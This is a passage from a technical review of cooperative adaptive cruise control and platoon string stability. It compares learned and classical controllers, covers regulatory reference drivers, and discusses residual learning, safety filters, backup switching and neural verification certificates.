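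The headway of 0.6 s also needs careful interpretation, because Theodosis and colleagues measure distance from the back of one car to the back of the next and set r to 10 m. For cars 4.5 m long travelling at 19 m/s, the gap between them is about 17 m, or 0.9 s of travel. At the same speed, a controller with a headway of 0.6 s and a standstill gap of 2 m would follow 3.5 m closer.

### How a weak baseline flatters a learned controller

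Suppose that a learned controller with a headway of 0.6 s enlarges the worst swing by 5 per cent per car. Whether it looks good depends on its opponent. In a simulation without lag or delay, the example ACC law and three variants give these results:

| Classical baseline | Worst growth per car | Better controller |
|---|---|---|
| ACC at 0.6 s, k1 = 0.5, k2 = 0.6 | 13% | Learned |
| The same, with k2 raised to 1.67 | None | Classical |
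| The same as the first, plus half the predecessor's acceleration by radio | 0.2% | Classical |
| The same as the first, at 1.2 s | None | Classical |

Changing one gain reverses the result, so experimenters should tune the baseline as thoroughly as the network. Researchers may run thousands of training episodes and keep the best of several policies, yet take the baseline's gains from an older paper. They may also score both controllers with the reward used to train the network, as Hart and colleagues did with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). This favors the network because the baseline's gains were chosen for a different objective.

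If the network receives the predecessor's acceleration and the formula does not, the experiment measures the benefit of radio communication as well as the benefit of learning. Adding the feedforward term to the formula fixes this. Extra information can also favour the classical controller, as in the Californian simulation, where FollowerStopper received the correct target speed and the learned policy did not.

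A longer headway makes string stability easier to achieve, so a classical controller tested at 1.2 s has an unfair advantage over a learned one tested at 0.6 s. Gunter and colleagues illustrate this with a controller whose gains are k1 = k2 = 0.5, which is string unstable at headways below 1.24 s and string stable at longer ones.

An unsuitable headway can also make a formula look bad. Theodosis and colleagues replayed a second OpenACC recording, in which four people drove behind an automated leader. Two drivers started more than 50 m back. When every simulated car had a headway of 0.8 s, the cars rushed to close the gaps, and the ACC law scored 153 for discomfort and used more fuel than the human drivers. Giving those two cars a headway of 1.5 s, with gains adjusted to match, cut the discomfort score to 9.9 and brought fuel use below that of the human drivers.

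Models of human drivers are the easiest baseline to bias, because the experimenter chooses how badly the drivers behave. The IDM has been used to represent both ACC and human drivers. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a simulation by Treiber and Helbing in which it represented ACC, and congestion almost disappeared when 20 per cent of cars had ACC. For the Interstate 24 controllers, Jang and colleagues used the IDM to represent human drivers, with parameters chosen to make waves grow. That was reasonable for training a controller to damp waves, but the reported fuel savings depend on those parameters. Ciuffo and colleagues similarly note that the results of automated traffic simulations in general vary widely with the assumptions about both automated cars and human drivers.

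### Reference drivers in vehicle regulations

Researchers have to choose their own reference controller because there is no official one. The closest thing to one is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways. It originally applied at up to 60 km/h, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

The regulation contains two models of a driver reacting to an emergency. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), these models separate crashes an automated system must avoid from those it only has to make less severe. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a rule derived from the regulation's main text, in which the car waits 0.35 s after the time to collision falls below a threshold and then brakes at 6 m/s².

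Both of the regulation's original models either do nothing or brake fully. The Joint Research Centre therefore proposed a third, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which starts braking gently when a situation first looks risky. In tests against real traffic data, it separated avoidable from unavoidable crashes better than the other models.

These models suit a driver's reaction time rather than a radio link. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the Fuzzy Safety Model's settings: a reaction time of 0.75 s, maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the follower and 7 m/s² for the other car, and a minimum distance of 2 m. In a simple stopping-distance calculation, a follower with these values needs a gap of

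22.5 + 75 − 64.3 + 2 = 35 m

at 30 m/s. A CACC car at a headway of 0.6 s keeps only 20 m. If a radio message cuts the reaction time to 0.1 s, the required gap falls to about 16 m.

Regulation 157 also sets a minimum following distance. In the text on Lexploria, a legal database, the time gap rises from 1.2 s at 20 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, where the minimum distance is 26.7 m. At that speed, a CACC car with a headway of 0.6 s and a standstill distance of 2 m would follow at 12 m. A controller that targeted the regulation's minimum would widen its gap at 60 km/h by 2.2 m for each extra metre per second. For string stability this acts like a headway of 2.2 s, which is more than enough for the example's gains. But the regulation's driver models represent one car in one emergency, so comparison with them would not reveal a follower that avoids crashes but amplifies every slow change in speed.

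Ciuffo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there were no legal requirements for putting ACC on the market, because it counted as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision. Ciuffo (2021) noted in slides that only an ISO standard existed for it. A later rule, UN Regulation 171, covers driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed, according to its text on EUR-Lex, so a system that controls only speed appears to fall outside it.

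CACC has its own standard, ISO 20035 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2019), which ISO confirmed after a review that began in 2024. Its introduction lists damping of traffic disturbances among the benefits of CACC, but no heading in its table of contents mentions string stability. The tests listed there for radio-linked cars cover communication range, the ability to identify the right vehicle, and changes between operating modes. The standard excludes coordinated platoons.

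The newest international rules do not provide a reference for CACC, so researchers still have to agree on one themselves. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument by the manufacturer that the system is safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on this approach instead of explicit performance figures. The framework also excludes assisted driving, as CTV News reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

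### A protocol for a fair comparison

For a fair test, both controllers should keep the same bumper-to-bumper gap in metres at each of several speeds, because definitions of headway differ. They should receive the same data with the same delay and noise, and control the same simulated car with the same acceleration limits. The experimenter should tune both with similar effort and choose the test scenarios beforehand. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the effect of scenario settings depends on the system under test, so settings chosen afterwards could favour either controller.

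The tests themselves should cover the known ways in which followers fail:

- Run platoons of well over 30 identical followers, since the electric sedan's string instability at its longest gap setting showed up in simulation only beyond about that length.
- Vary the leader's speed in sine waves with periods from 2 to 120 s and sizes from 0.5 to 5 m/s, around several average speeds. Leave out combinations that would exceed the leader's brakes. Whether a nonlinear controller damps a swing can depend on both its size and the average speed.
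- Make the leader brake at 8 m/s² to a standstill, with followers that can brake equally hard and with followers limited to 6 m/s². Record the shortest starting gap that avoids a collision.
- Drop a fifth of the messages at random, then all of them for ten seconds. Repeat the tests with message delays of up to 0.5 s.
- Change the car without retuning either controller. Lags from 0.1 to 1.1 s would cover most of the vehicles described so far, and some runs should include brakes and engines that deliver less than the controller commands.

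The results should include the worst case as well as the average. A follower whose speed gain averages 0.97 over all frequencies is not string stable if the gain reaches 1.10 at one of them, and ten such followers in a row would enlarge a speed swing at that frequency by a factor of 2.6. For a learned controller, the worst case should also cover several training runs, since the best of them may have been lucky. Collision counts need many test runs. If 300 randomly chosen emergencies produce no crash, the true crash rate could be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

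## Keeping a classical controller inside a learned system

Proving anything about a whole neural policy is difficult, so many designers keep a classical controller in the car and limit what the network can do. The network can add a correction to the classical command, drive with a filter that changes unsafe commands, or drive with a monitor that can switch to a backup controller. Any guarantee then comes from the classical part and covers only what the designers have proved about it.

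### Adding a learned correction

A residual controller adds an acceleration computed by a network to one computed by a formula, and sends the sum to the engine and brakes. *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Jiang, Choi and Sun, 2024) uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as the formula. Jiang, Choi and Sun had found that networks that commanded the acceleration directly often trained unstably and needed arbitrary safety limits. Each car's network receives the car's speed, acceleration, gap and relative speed, plus messages from the cars directly ahead and behind. Two other networks generate these messages, one for each direction.

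The simulated platoons followed leaders recorded on Interstate 80 in California. With ten cars, the followers' acceleration, measured as the square root of its summed squares, was 67 per cent of the leader's under the IDM alone and 50 per cent with the learned adjustment. With twenty cars, it was 71 and 52 per cent, although the network had trained with only ten. Like the variance that Hart and colleagues used, this measure is not very sensitive to slow swings.

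Jiang and colleagues say that building on a car-following model ensures "a lower bound on model performance", but such a bound requires a limit on the network's adjustment, and they state none. If the IDM commands 3 m/s² of braking and the network adds 3 m/s² of acceleration, the car doesn't brake at all. In a milder failure among their results, one policy, trained with a different algorithm and without messages, raised the number of time-to-collision values below 1.5 s from 79 under the IDM alone to 100.

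Capping the network's correction protects a single follower but does not keep a line of cars string stable. The example ACC law (k1 = 0.5, k2 = 0.6) is string stable at a headway of 1.2 s. If the network subtracts 0.4 m/s² for every 1 m/s of relative speed, k2 falls to 0.2 and the worst swing grows by 9 per cent per car. When the car ahead swings by 1 m/s, this correction never exceeds 0.3 m/s², so a cap of 0.3 m/s² would have no effect on it. The cap would limit how far a constant correction can shift the gap, in this case to 0.6 m. To protect string stability, a designer has to limit the correction relative to the disturbance that causes it.

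### A network with limited gain

In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026) build such a limit into the network. Their controller has three parts.

The **nominal controller** is a linear law that responds to the spacing error, the relative speed and the car's own acceleration. It adds the predecessor's command, received by radio, and smooths the sum with a time constant equal to the headway, much as the Ploeg controller does. A program chooses the feedback gains by solving matrix inequalities. A solution guarantees that the car settles, that a disturbance of a given energy causes a limited deviation, and that commands do not grow from car to car.

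The disturbance observer compares the car's actual acceleration with the acceleration its model predicts. It treats the difference as a disturbance, such as a slope or a wrong value for the car's mass, and subtracts its estimate of that disturbance from the next command. With the settings in the test, it removes nearly two-thirds of an error in the estimate in one second.

The recurrent network has one memory state and two nonlinear units, and it corrects what the observer misses. Its inputs are the vehicle's state and the latest prediction error. It learns from stored drives to estimate a future penalty that includes tracking errors and the size of the correction. The controller applies the correction with the lowest estimated penalty. After training, a program moves most of the weights to the nearest values that keep the network's gain below a chosen limit.

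The proof for one car uses two inequalities. Let x be the size of the car's deviation, μ that of the network's correction and δ that of the disturbance left over by the observer, all measured by energy. Then

x ≤ γd(μ + δ) and μ ≤ γm(x + δ),

where γd is the gain of the nominal loop and γm that of the correction. A deviation causes a correction, which causes a further deviation, and each round multiplies the effect by at most γdγm. If this product is below 1, the rounds add up to a finite total:

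x ≤ δ × γd(1 + γm)/(1 − γdγm).

This is the small-gain condition. It holds whatever the network has learned, because it uses only the limit on the network's gain.

Delgado and colleagues publish their feedback gains but no values for γd or γm. If their controller is treated as continuous, those feedback gains imply a γd of about 2, so γm would have to stay below about 0.5. With γm = 0.3, the proven bound on the deviation is 6.5 times the disturbance, compared with twice the disturbance if the network is off. The theorem guarantees that the network cannot make the loop unstable, but its worst-case bound is more than three times as large with the network as without it, so any improvement has to come from training.

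The product condition applies to one car behind a steady predecessor. The platoon needs a stricter condition,

γm(gξγ1 + gω) < 1,

where γ1 limits how much disturbances on all the cars can add to any one car's command, and gξ and gω convert commands and disturbances into deviations. For the nominal controller, γ1 is finite however long the line. Slow disturbances, which a line damps least, hardly affect the next car's command, and the bound on the effect from a car n places further ahead falls in proportion to 1/n^1.5.

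If the nominal controller is string unstable, these contributions grow with distance, so this proof fails for any network with nonzero output. The network might still make the controller string stable, but a limit on its gain cannot guarantee that. At a headway of 0.6 s, the example ACC law needs k2 to rise by about 0.92 to become string stable. A gain limit that permits this increase also permits an equal decrease, which would prevent the car from settling even behind a leader at constant speed.

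Delgado and colleagues tested the design on three small wheeled vehicles, a leader and two followers, with a nominal mass of 4 kg each. The controllers ran at 50 Hz with a headway of 1 s, and the vehicles exchanged data by Wi-Fi. The root-mean-square errors were:

| | Nominal controller | With the network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, follower 1 | 0.063 m/s | 0.043 m/s | 32.6% |
| Speed, follower 2 | 0.056 m/s | 0.040 m/s | 29.6% |
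| Spacing, follower 1 | 21.7 cm | 12.8 cm | 40.9% |
| Spacing, follower 2 | 13.6 cm | 11.9 cm | 12.2% |

The network reduced both followers' spacing errors, but it reduced the first follower's more. The second follower's error was 63 per cent of the first's under the nominal controller and 93 per cent with the network. The error still decreased from the first follower to the second, and two followers are too few to show a trend, but the test provides no evidence that the network improved damping along the line.

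The only comparison was with the nominal controller, so a better-tuned classical law might have achieved the same reductions. It is also unclear whether the disturbance observer was running in the nominal test. If it wasn't, some of the improvement is due to the observer. The proofs assume that the vehicle delivers every command exactly, so they do not cover a car that is already braking as hard as it can.

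### Filtering unsafe commands

Safety filters, such as the one Molnar and colleagues suggest adding to a string-stable controller, usually rely on a control barrier function. This is a quantity that is positive while the car is safe, with a rule that limits how fast it may fall.

For a time headway, let the smallest permitted gap be rm + hm·v. These values can be smaller than the r and h that the controller aims for. The safety margin is

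B = gap − rm − hm·v.

The gap changes at the rate v₀ − v and the speed at the rate a, so

dB/dt = v₀ − v − hm·a.

The rule lets the margin shrink at a rate of at most α times its current size, that is, dB/dt ≥ −αB. A margin that shrinks this way decays exponentially and never becomes negative. Solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ (v₀ − v + αB)/hm.

The filter passes on the network's command if it is below this limit and otherwise replaces it with the limit.

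For example, with rm = 2 m, hm = 0.6 s and α = 0.5 per second, a follower driving at 30 m/s, 25 m behind a car doing 27 m/s, has a margin of 25 − 2 − 18 = 5 m. Its acceleration limit is (−3 + 2.5)/0.6, or −0.83 m/s². If the network commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 0.83 m/s² instead. If the network commands 1 m/s² of braking, the filter passes the command through unchanged.

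This guarantees the minimum gap for any network, provided the car starts with a positive margin, measures the gap and speeds correctly, and delivers the filtered acceleration immediately. The last assumption is the weakest. If the car reaches the minimum gap at 30 m/s behind a stationary vehicle, the acceleration limit is −30/0.6 = −50 m/s², which no car can achieve.

When the filter's limit sets the car's acceleration, the car follows an ACC law with k1 = α/hm and k2 = 1/hm. This law is string stable if the car has no lag. It also meets the safety condition of Theodosis and colleagues, hk2 ≥ 1. They show that with strong gains, a car can start closer than its target gap and keep the safety guarantee. With h = 1 s, k2 = 1 and k1 = 2, a starting gap of r + 0.5v is enough.

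A filter that keeps a car's gap at or above a standstill distance plus a headway term does not guarantee string stability, because it limits how fast the car may drive but not how slowly. For example, a follower that comes to a full stop whenever the car ahead brakes lightly satisfies the constraint but is not string stable. *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) incorrectly asserts that any controller satisfying this constraint is string stable. The result holds for a car that keeps the gap exactly equal to the minimum.

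For the same reason, adding a filter does not make a string-unstable controller string-stable. If the example ACC law runs under the filter just described, with a headway of 0.6 s and a standstill distance of 5 m, the margin in steady driving is 3 m. At the worst frequency, the filter first acts when the speed of the car ahead swings by about 3.5 m/s. A swing of 1 m/s at the front reaches that size after ten followers, and until then the line behaves as if it had no filter. Further back, the filter probably slows the growth, but the frequency test doesn't apply to a car that alternates between two laws.

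### Switching to a backup

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain how a barrier condition that checks only the next time step can let a car reach a position from which it cannot brake in time. For example, if the condition lets the margin shrink by 20 per cent in each 0.1 s step, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h may keep its speed until the margin is 7 m, but it needs 16 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

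Backup-based methods instead check that the car can still reach a safe state. The designer chooses a backup policy, such as full braking, and a set of states in which the car can stay safely, such as standing still. At each update, a program simulates the car under the network for a short time and then under the backup. If the simulated car avoids a collision and ends in the safe set, the network keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over, which is safe because the previous check confirmed that it would work from the current state.

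Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three versions:

- Model predictive shielding simulates one update interval under the network's control and then the backup. If the check fails, it switches to the backup completely.
- Gatekeeper tries many switching times and keeps the network in control if any of them works, so it never intervenes where shielding would not.
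- A backup control barrier function uses the simulated escape to set limits on the command, then applies the permitted command closest to the network's.

In a simulated motorway drive, the car's own lane was clear, another vehicle occupied the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre was a change to the empty lane beyond it. The ordinary controller could have driven safely throughout. It stayed in control 100 per cent of the time with gatekeeper, 68 per cent with shielding and 61 per cent with the backup barrier function, averaged over only five runs. All three methods depend on an accurate model and a good backup, and a poor backup makes them intervene more.

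In car-following, the backup can determine the shortest usable headway. A monitor might check every 0.1 s whether the follower could still stop in time if the leader braked as hard as possible. In the earlier emergency stop from 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 6 m/s², so the gap must be at least about 22 m. A CACC car at a headway of 0.6 s has only 20 m, so the monitor would switch to full braking in steady traffic. If both cars could brake equally hard, a gap of 3 m, the distance the follower covers between checks, would be enough.

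A designer could use a milder backup, such as ACC, but a car that reverts from CACC to ACC amplifies swings until it has widened its gap. Even if a monitor proves that the car can always avoid a collision, that proof does not cover the cars behind it. The idea of letting a trusted controller take over from a more capable one is older than learned driving. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) traces the connection to Simplex, an earlier safety architecture based on such a switch.

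The method that Xu and colleagues propose predicts each vehicle braking to a standstill along its route, then looks for the smallest change to the network's command that keeps this escape open. They put several filters on the same ten deliberately unsafe policies and simulated connected vehicles at a roundabout and an intersection, with 60 runs per filter:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to backup per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
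|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | – |
| Five one-step barrier filters | 0.25–1.22 | 60 | – |
| Backup barrier function, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Braking to standstill (proposed) | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a moment when no permitted command satisfied the safety condition. This result probably carries over to car-following, where braking limits cause the same problem. The safety guarantee may not carry over, because it assumes that every vehicle is connected, uses the same filter and shares its state and route without delay. It also covers only the moments when the controller updates, every 0.1 s.

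### Can an intervention amplify a disturbance?

An intervention that prevents a collision can make the follower brake harder than the car ahead, especially if it comes late. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 29.5 m, and the leader slows to 27 m/s at 1 m/s². A faulty network in the follower commands no braking at all, so the time-headway filter (rm = 2 m, hm = 0.6 s) has to do everything. The follower's hardest braking depends on α:

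| α | Hardest braking by the follower |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 0.9 m/s² |
| 1 per second | 1.4 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 2.0 m/s² |

A small α makes the filter act early and gently. A large α makes it act later, so it has to remove the whole speed difference in a shorter distance. With α = 2, the follower brakes twice as hard as the leader, even though the filter's own law is string stable, because string stability assumes that the law has controlled the car from the start. The damage is limited in this case because the follower's speed never drops below 27 m/s and the braking doubles only once. A third car with the same fault would also brake at about 2 m/s².

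A monitor that switches to full braking can do worse. If the leader brakes gently, the monitor could make the follower brake at 6 m/s², which could trigger the monitor in the next car. Shielding made twenty times as many switches as the method Xu and colleagues propose, so the choice of filter could greatly affect the traffic behind.

There is little direct evidence. Xu and colleagues also replayed recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 vehicles, replacing the human drivers with filtered policies. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. But the median jerk was about four times that of the human drivers. Some of this may come from the policies themselves, since neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk. In one case, a circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s because the filter had let another car enter in front of it. The study did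 not measure how disturbances pass along a line of cars.

One way to reduce the problem is to train the network so that the filter seldom has to act. Xu and Alrifaee turned violations of a one-step barrier condition into a training penalty, partly because filtering is hard to compute when many vehicles interact. In the later tests by Xu and colleagues, a penalty of this kind hardly helped. Without the filter, policies trained with it collided 0.71 times per km, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with a penalty based on time to collision. Policies trained with a penalty based on braking to a standstill collided only 0.05 times per km, but this rose to 0.59 on an unfamiliar map, so the filter was still necessary. After further training with the filter running and a penalty for each intervention, the filter changed 6.1 per cent of commands, down from 13.7 per cent.

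In *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026) analyze a classical controller that uses only onboard sensors. When the follower is faster than the car ahead, its required gap includes the extra distance it needs to brake. They prove that the cars never collide, even at the limits of their brakes and engines, and that each follower's speed stays within the range of its predecessor's speeds so far, plus or minus a fixed offset. Much of this offset comes from the braking distance. When the predecessor speeds up, the required gap shrinks, and the follower can use the spare distance to go faster than its predecessor ever did.

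The offset can add up from car to car. In the first simulation, where the speed limit is 10 m/s, it is at least 1.4 m/s per car, so after about seven cars the simple form of the bound allows any speed up to the limit. The proof also requires a headway of about 4.6 s there. A second simulation used a headway of 1.1 s, far below what the proof requires, and the 20 followers still avoided a collision, though the smallest gap was only 0.3 m.

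The simulated platoons behaved better than the bound suggests. In the first scenario, the largest difference in speed from the leader was about 7.2 m/s with both 5 and 100 followers. Trakas and colleagues do not claim this shows damping in longer platoons, and they leave open whether a bound exists that does not grow with the number of cars.

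## Proving string stability for neural-network controllers

Delgado and colleagues proved string stability by limiting the gain of a network that only corrects a classical control law. When a network computes the whole command, there is no classical controller to provide a guarantee, so the proof has to cover the network itself.

### The linear test

Near steady driving, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear controller, so an engineer can test it like one. The engineer first finds an equilibrium, which at 20 m/s is the gap at which the network commands zero acceleration when the car ahead is also doing 20 m/s. The engineer then measures how the commanded acceleration responds to small changes in each input. If an extra 0.1 m of gap raises the acceleration by 0.01 m/s², the sensitivity to the gap is 0.1 per second squared. These sensitivities are derivatives, which the software used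 to train networks can calculate exactly. Finally, the engineer puts them into the criterion b² − c² ≥ 2a, where a, b and c are again the sensitivities to the gap, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead.

An invented network might give these results:

| Steady speed | a | b | c | b² − c² | 2a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | String stable |
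| 10 m/s | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | String unstable |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models*, turned this idea into a general procedure. It finds the steady states by optimisation and replaces the network with a smooth approximation, since many networks have kinks where no derivative exists. It then applies one criterion to networks that use only the present situation and another to recurrent networks, which also use several past time steps. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on one published network of each kind, and its predictions agreed with simulations both times.

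### Putting the criterion into training

In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a network to pass the linear test. Their network learned car-following from a large language model, DeepSeek V2.5, instead of from recorded drivers. They described 10,000 traffic situations to the language model, asked it five times for an acceleration in each, and kept the most common answer, because the model sometimes made arithmetic errors. In one situation, it miscalculated the time to collision and answered −5 m/s², while its other four answers were 1 m/s². A small network then learned to reproduce the chosen answers from the speed, gap and relative speed.

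Training minimises a number called the loss, which here has three parts:

loss = imitation error + 5,000 × monotonicity penalty + 0.9 × string-stability penalty.

The monotonicity penalty discourages responses in the wrong direction, such as accelerating less when the gap grows. It also makes the equilibria easier to find, because a network with inconsistent responses can have several equilibrium gaps at the same speed. The string-stability penalty calculates b² − c² − 2a at a set of equilibria and penalises the lowest value if it is negative.

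Without the string-stability penalty, the network was string unstable at every equilibrium. With a penalty weight of 0.6, it matched real trajectories best but was still string unstable. With a weight of 0.9, it was string stable at all the equilibria. Wang and colleagues then simulated a line of 100 cars travelling at about 5 m/s, in which the first car slowed by 1.5 m/s and recovered. The disturbance grew along the line with the unpenalised network and shrank with the final one.

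The result at a weight of 0.6 shows why adding a penalty does not prove string stability. Training minimises the total loss, so some instability can remain if it allows a smaller imitation error. Wang and colleagues found this out only by running the linear test afterwards. Even a penalty of zero covers only the situations sampled in training. *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, the trajectory predictor that penalises growing disturbances, still amplified them in 0.65 per cent of its forecasts for German motorway traffic and in about 4 per cent of those for Californian recordings not used in training.

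Checking the final network gives better evidence of string stability than the penalty does, but the check covers only the listed equilibria and small disturbances around them.

### A certificate for each vehicle

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, aim for a proof that covers a whole region of gaps and speeds. They consider the linear approach of Zhang and colleagues too inaccurate for rigorous verification. The property they prove is scalable input-to-state stability (sISS), which requires that, at every time step,

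largest deviation in the platoon ≤ β(largest initial deviation, number of steps) + μ(largest disturbance on any vehicle).

This definition closely resembles Besselink and Johansson's disturbance string stability, but it applies to a controller that acts in discrete time steps. As in their definition, the first term decays to zero, and both functions must be the same for platoons of every length.

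The proof uses a stability certificate for each vehicle. This is a function V, known as a Lyapunov function, that gives the vehicle a score of zero at equilibrium and a higher score the further it is from equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues use a neural network for this function too. For a car that responds only to the car ahead, the scores must satisfy

next score ≤ γ₁ × own score + γ₂ × score of the car ahead + ψ × disturbance.

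The coupling gains γ₁ and γ₂ must sum to at most 1 − ε, where ε > 0 is the same for every vehicle. If a car responds to more vehicles, each additional vehicle adds a term and a gain to the sum.

Suppose car 1 follows a steady leader with γ₁ = 0.9, and car 2 follows car 1 with γ₁ = 0.8 and γ₂ = 0.15. Car 2's gains add up to 0.95, so ε is 0.05. If car 1 starts with a score of 10 and car 2 with a score of 2, and nothing else disturbs them, the inequality allows at most these scores:

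| Step | Car 1 | Car 2 | 10 × 0.95ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

Car 2's score may more than double, because car 1 passes on part of its deviation, but neither score can exceed the limit in the last column. The same holds for any number of cars. Each car's next score is at most a weighted sum of the platoon's present scores, and the weights add up to at most 0.95, so the largest score in the platoon falls by at least 5 per cent at every step.

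If gusts add at most 0.2 to every car's score at each step, the largest score eventually settles at or below 0.2/0.05 = 4, however many cars there are. With gains of 0.8 and 0.25, which sum to 1.05, the bound could grow at every step. This certificate would then fail to prove string stability, though the platoon might still be string stable.

### Finding and repairing violations

The inequality must hold at each of the infinitely many states in the region. A program called a verifier can check them all by working with ranges of values instead of single points. Suppose the claim is that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Over the whole range, x² is at least 0 and x is at most 1, so the expression is at least −0.7, which is too low a bound to prove the claim. If the verifier cuts the range into 32 equal pieces and bounds each piece in the same way, the lowest bound is about 0.02,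 so the claim is true for every x in the range.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how a widely used verifier applies this to networks. The verifier encloses the whole calculation, including the controller, the car and the certificate, between sloping straight-line bounds, which are tighter than the flat ones in the example. It splits only the pieces that remain undecided, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. The verifier either proves the inequality, finds a state that violates it, or runs out of time.

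Zhou and colleagues alternate between training and verification. They start with a policy from reinforcement learning and 30,000 sampled situations. Training adjusts the policy, the certificates and the coupling gains together to reduce violations, and a further penalty keeps the policy close to the original. The program rescales the gains so that they always sum to 1 − ε. The verifier then searches the region for a violation. If it finds one, the program adds that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data, so that the network learns to handle the surrounding area too, and training resumes. For the platoon, two rounds were enough. Training relies on penalties, but the proof comes from the verifier's final search, which finds no violations.

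Checking every car in a long platoon this way would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues reuse certificates. Two cars that respond identically and have the same kind of neighbours have the same inequality, so checking one is enough. If each car responds only to those ahead, adding a car at the back requires checking only the new car.

Cars that differ slightly can share a certificate under stricter conditions. Suppose a certificate works for a car that delivers 80 per cent of the commanded acceleration and for one that delivers 120 per cent. It then works for every car in between, provided the score function is convex (bowl-shaped) and the car's next state depends linearly on that percentage.

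Reuse saved a great deal of time on long platoons that mixed automated and human-driven cars:

| Vehicles | Method | Training and verification |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every vehicle | 1,773 s |
| 10 | Reused certificates | 1,108 s |
| 50 | Every vehicle | Unfinished after 4 hours |
| 50 | Reused certificates | 1,108 s |

Verifying fifty vehicles took no longer than verifying ten because there were no more distinct cases to check. Reuse helped less when Zhou and colleagues added five vehicles to a verified platoon of five. It cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds, but total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because retraining took up most of it.

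### Why the size of the disturbance matters

Zhou and colleagues also simulated the platoon with speed swings of two sizes, both with a period of 15 seconds. They measured the speed gain by energy and recorded the highest value between any two neighbouring cars:

| Controller | Gain at 4 m/s | Gain at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Policy with an older certificate, for stability but not string stability | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
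| Policy with the sISS certificate | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

When the leader's speed swings by 4 m/s, the original policy has a gain of 1.0011, which would enlarge the swing by only about 12 per cent over a hundred followers. A linear controller would have the same gain for a 7 m/s swing, but the original policy's gain rises to 4.6. The follower's response is probably not just a larger copy of the leader's swing, since that would be a swing of about 32 m/s. The measure counts every deviation from the steady speed, so a follower that stopped or fell far behind would also produce a high ratio.

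A linear test could not have predicted this jump, because it uses only the network's sensitivities at equilibrium. The policy with the older certificate shows this limitation even more clearly, since it passes at 4 m/s and fails at 7 m/s. Zhou, Dong and Zhu examined the same weakness in ordinary car-following models in *Applicability of Transfer Function to Disturbance Growth Estimation and Traffic Stability*. They point out that transfer functions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as small, slow disturbances, and can therefore misjudge both how a disturbance grows and whether traffic is stable.

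A road experiment shows a similar effect with human drivers. For *Learning human driver dynamics from experiments*, Szaksz, Ji and colleagues (2026) had two people each drive a car behind an automated car on a straight road. The automated car received the last car's position and speed by radio and behaved as if it were following that car. This turned the three cars into a virtual ring, in which every disturbance comes back to the car that started it. During one run, the last driver deliberately braked twice. The oscillation died out after the first braking but persisted after the second.

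Szaksz and colleagues trained a small network on each driver's behaviour, then simulated the three-car ring with these networks in place of the drivers. When they raised the drivers' delays from about 1 s to 1.5 s, the simulated cars settled at a steady 23 m/s, but braking once for 1.5 s set off an oscillation that never died out. This ring would have passed a linear stability test at 23 m/s. The experiment used a closed ring, but the test fails for the same reason on an open line of cars.

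The certified policy's gain barely changes with the size of the swing, as the certificate should ensure. However, the policy damps the swing only slightly, with a gain of 0.993 at this period. A classical follower that perfectly kept a headway of 0.6 s would have a gain of 0.97. Zhou and colleagues do not compare their policy with a classical controller at the same headway. They also report gains for only one period, although production ACC can damp a 15-second swing and still amplify one that lasts a minute.

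### What the proof assumes

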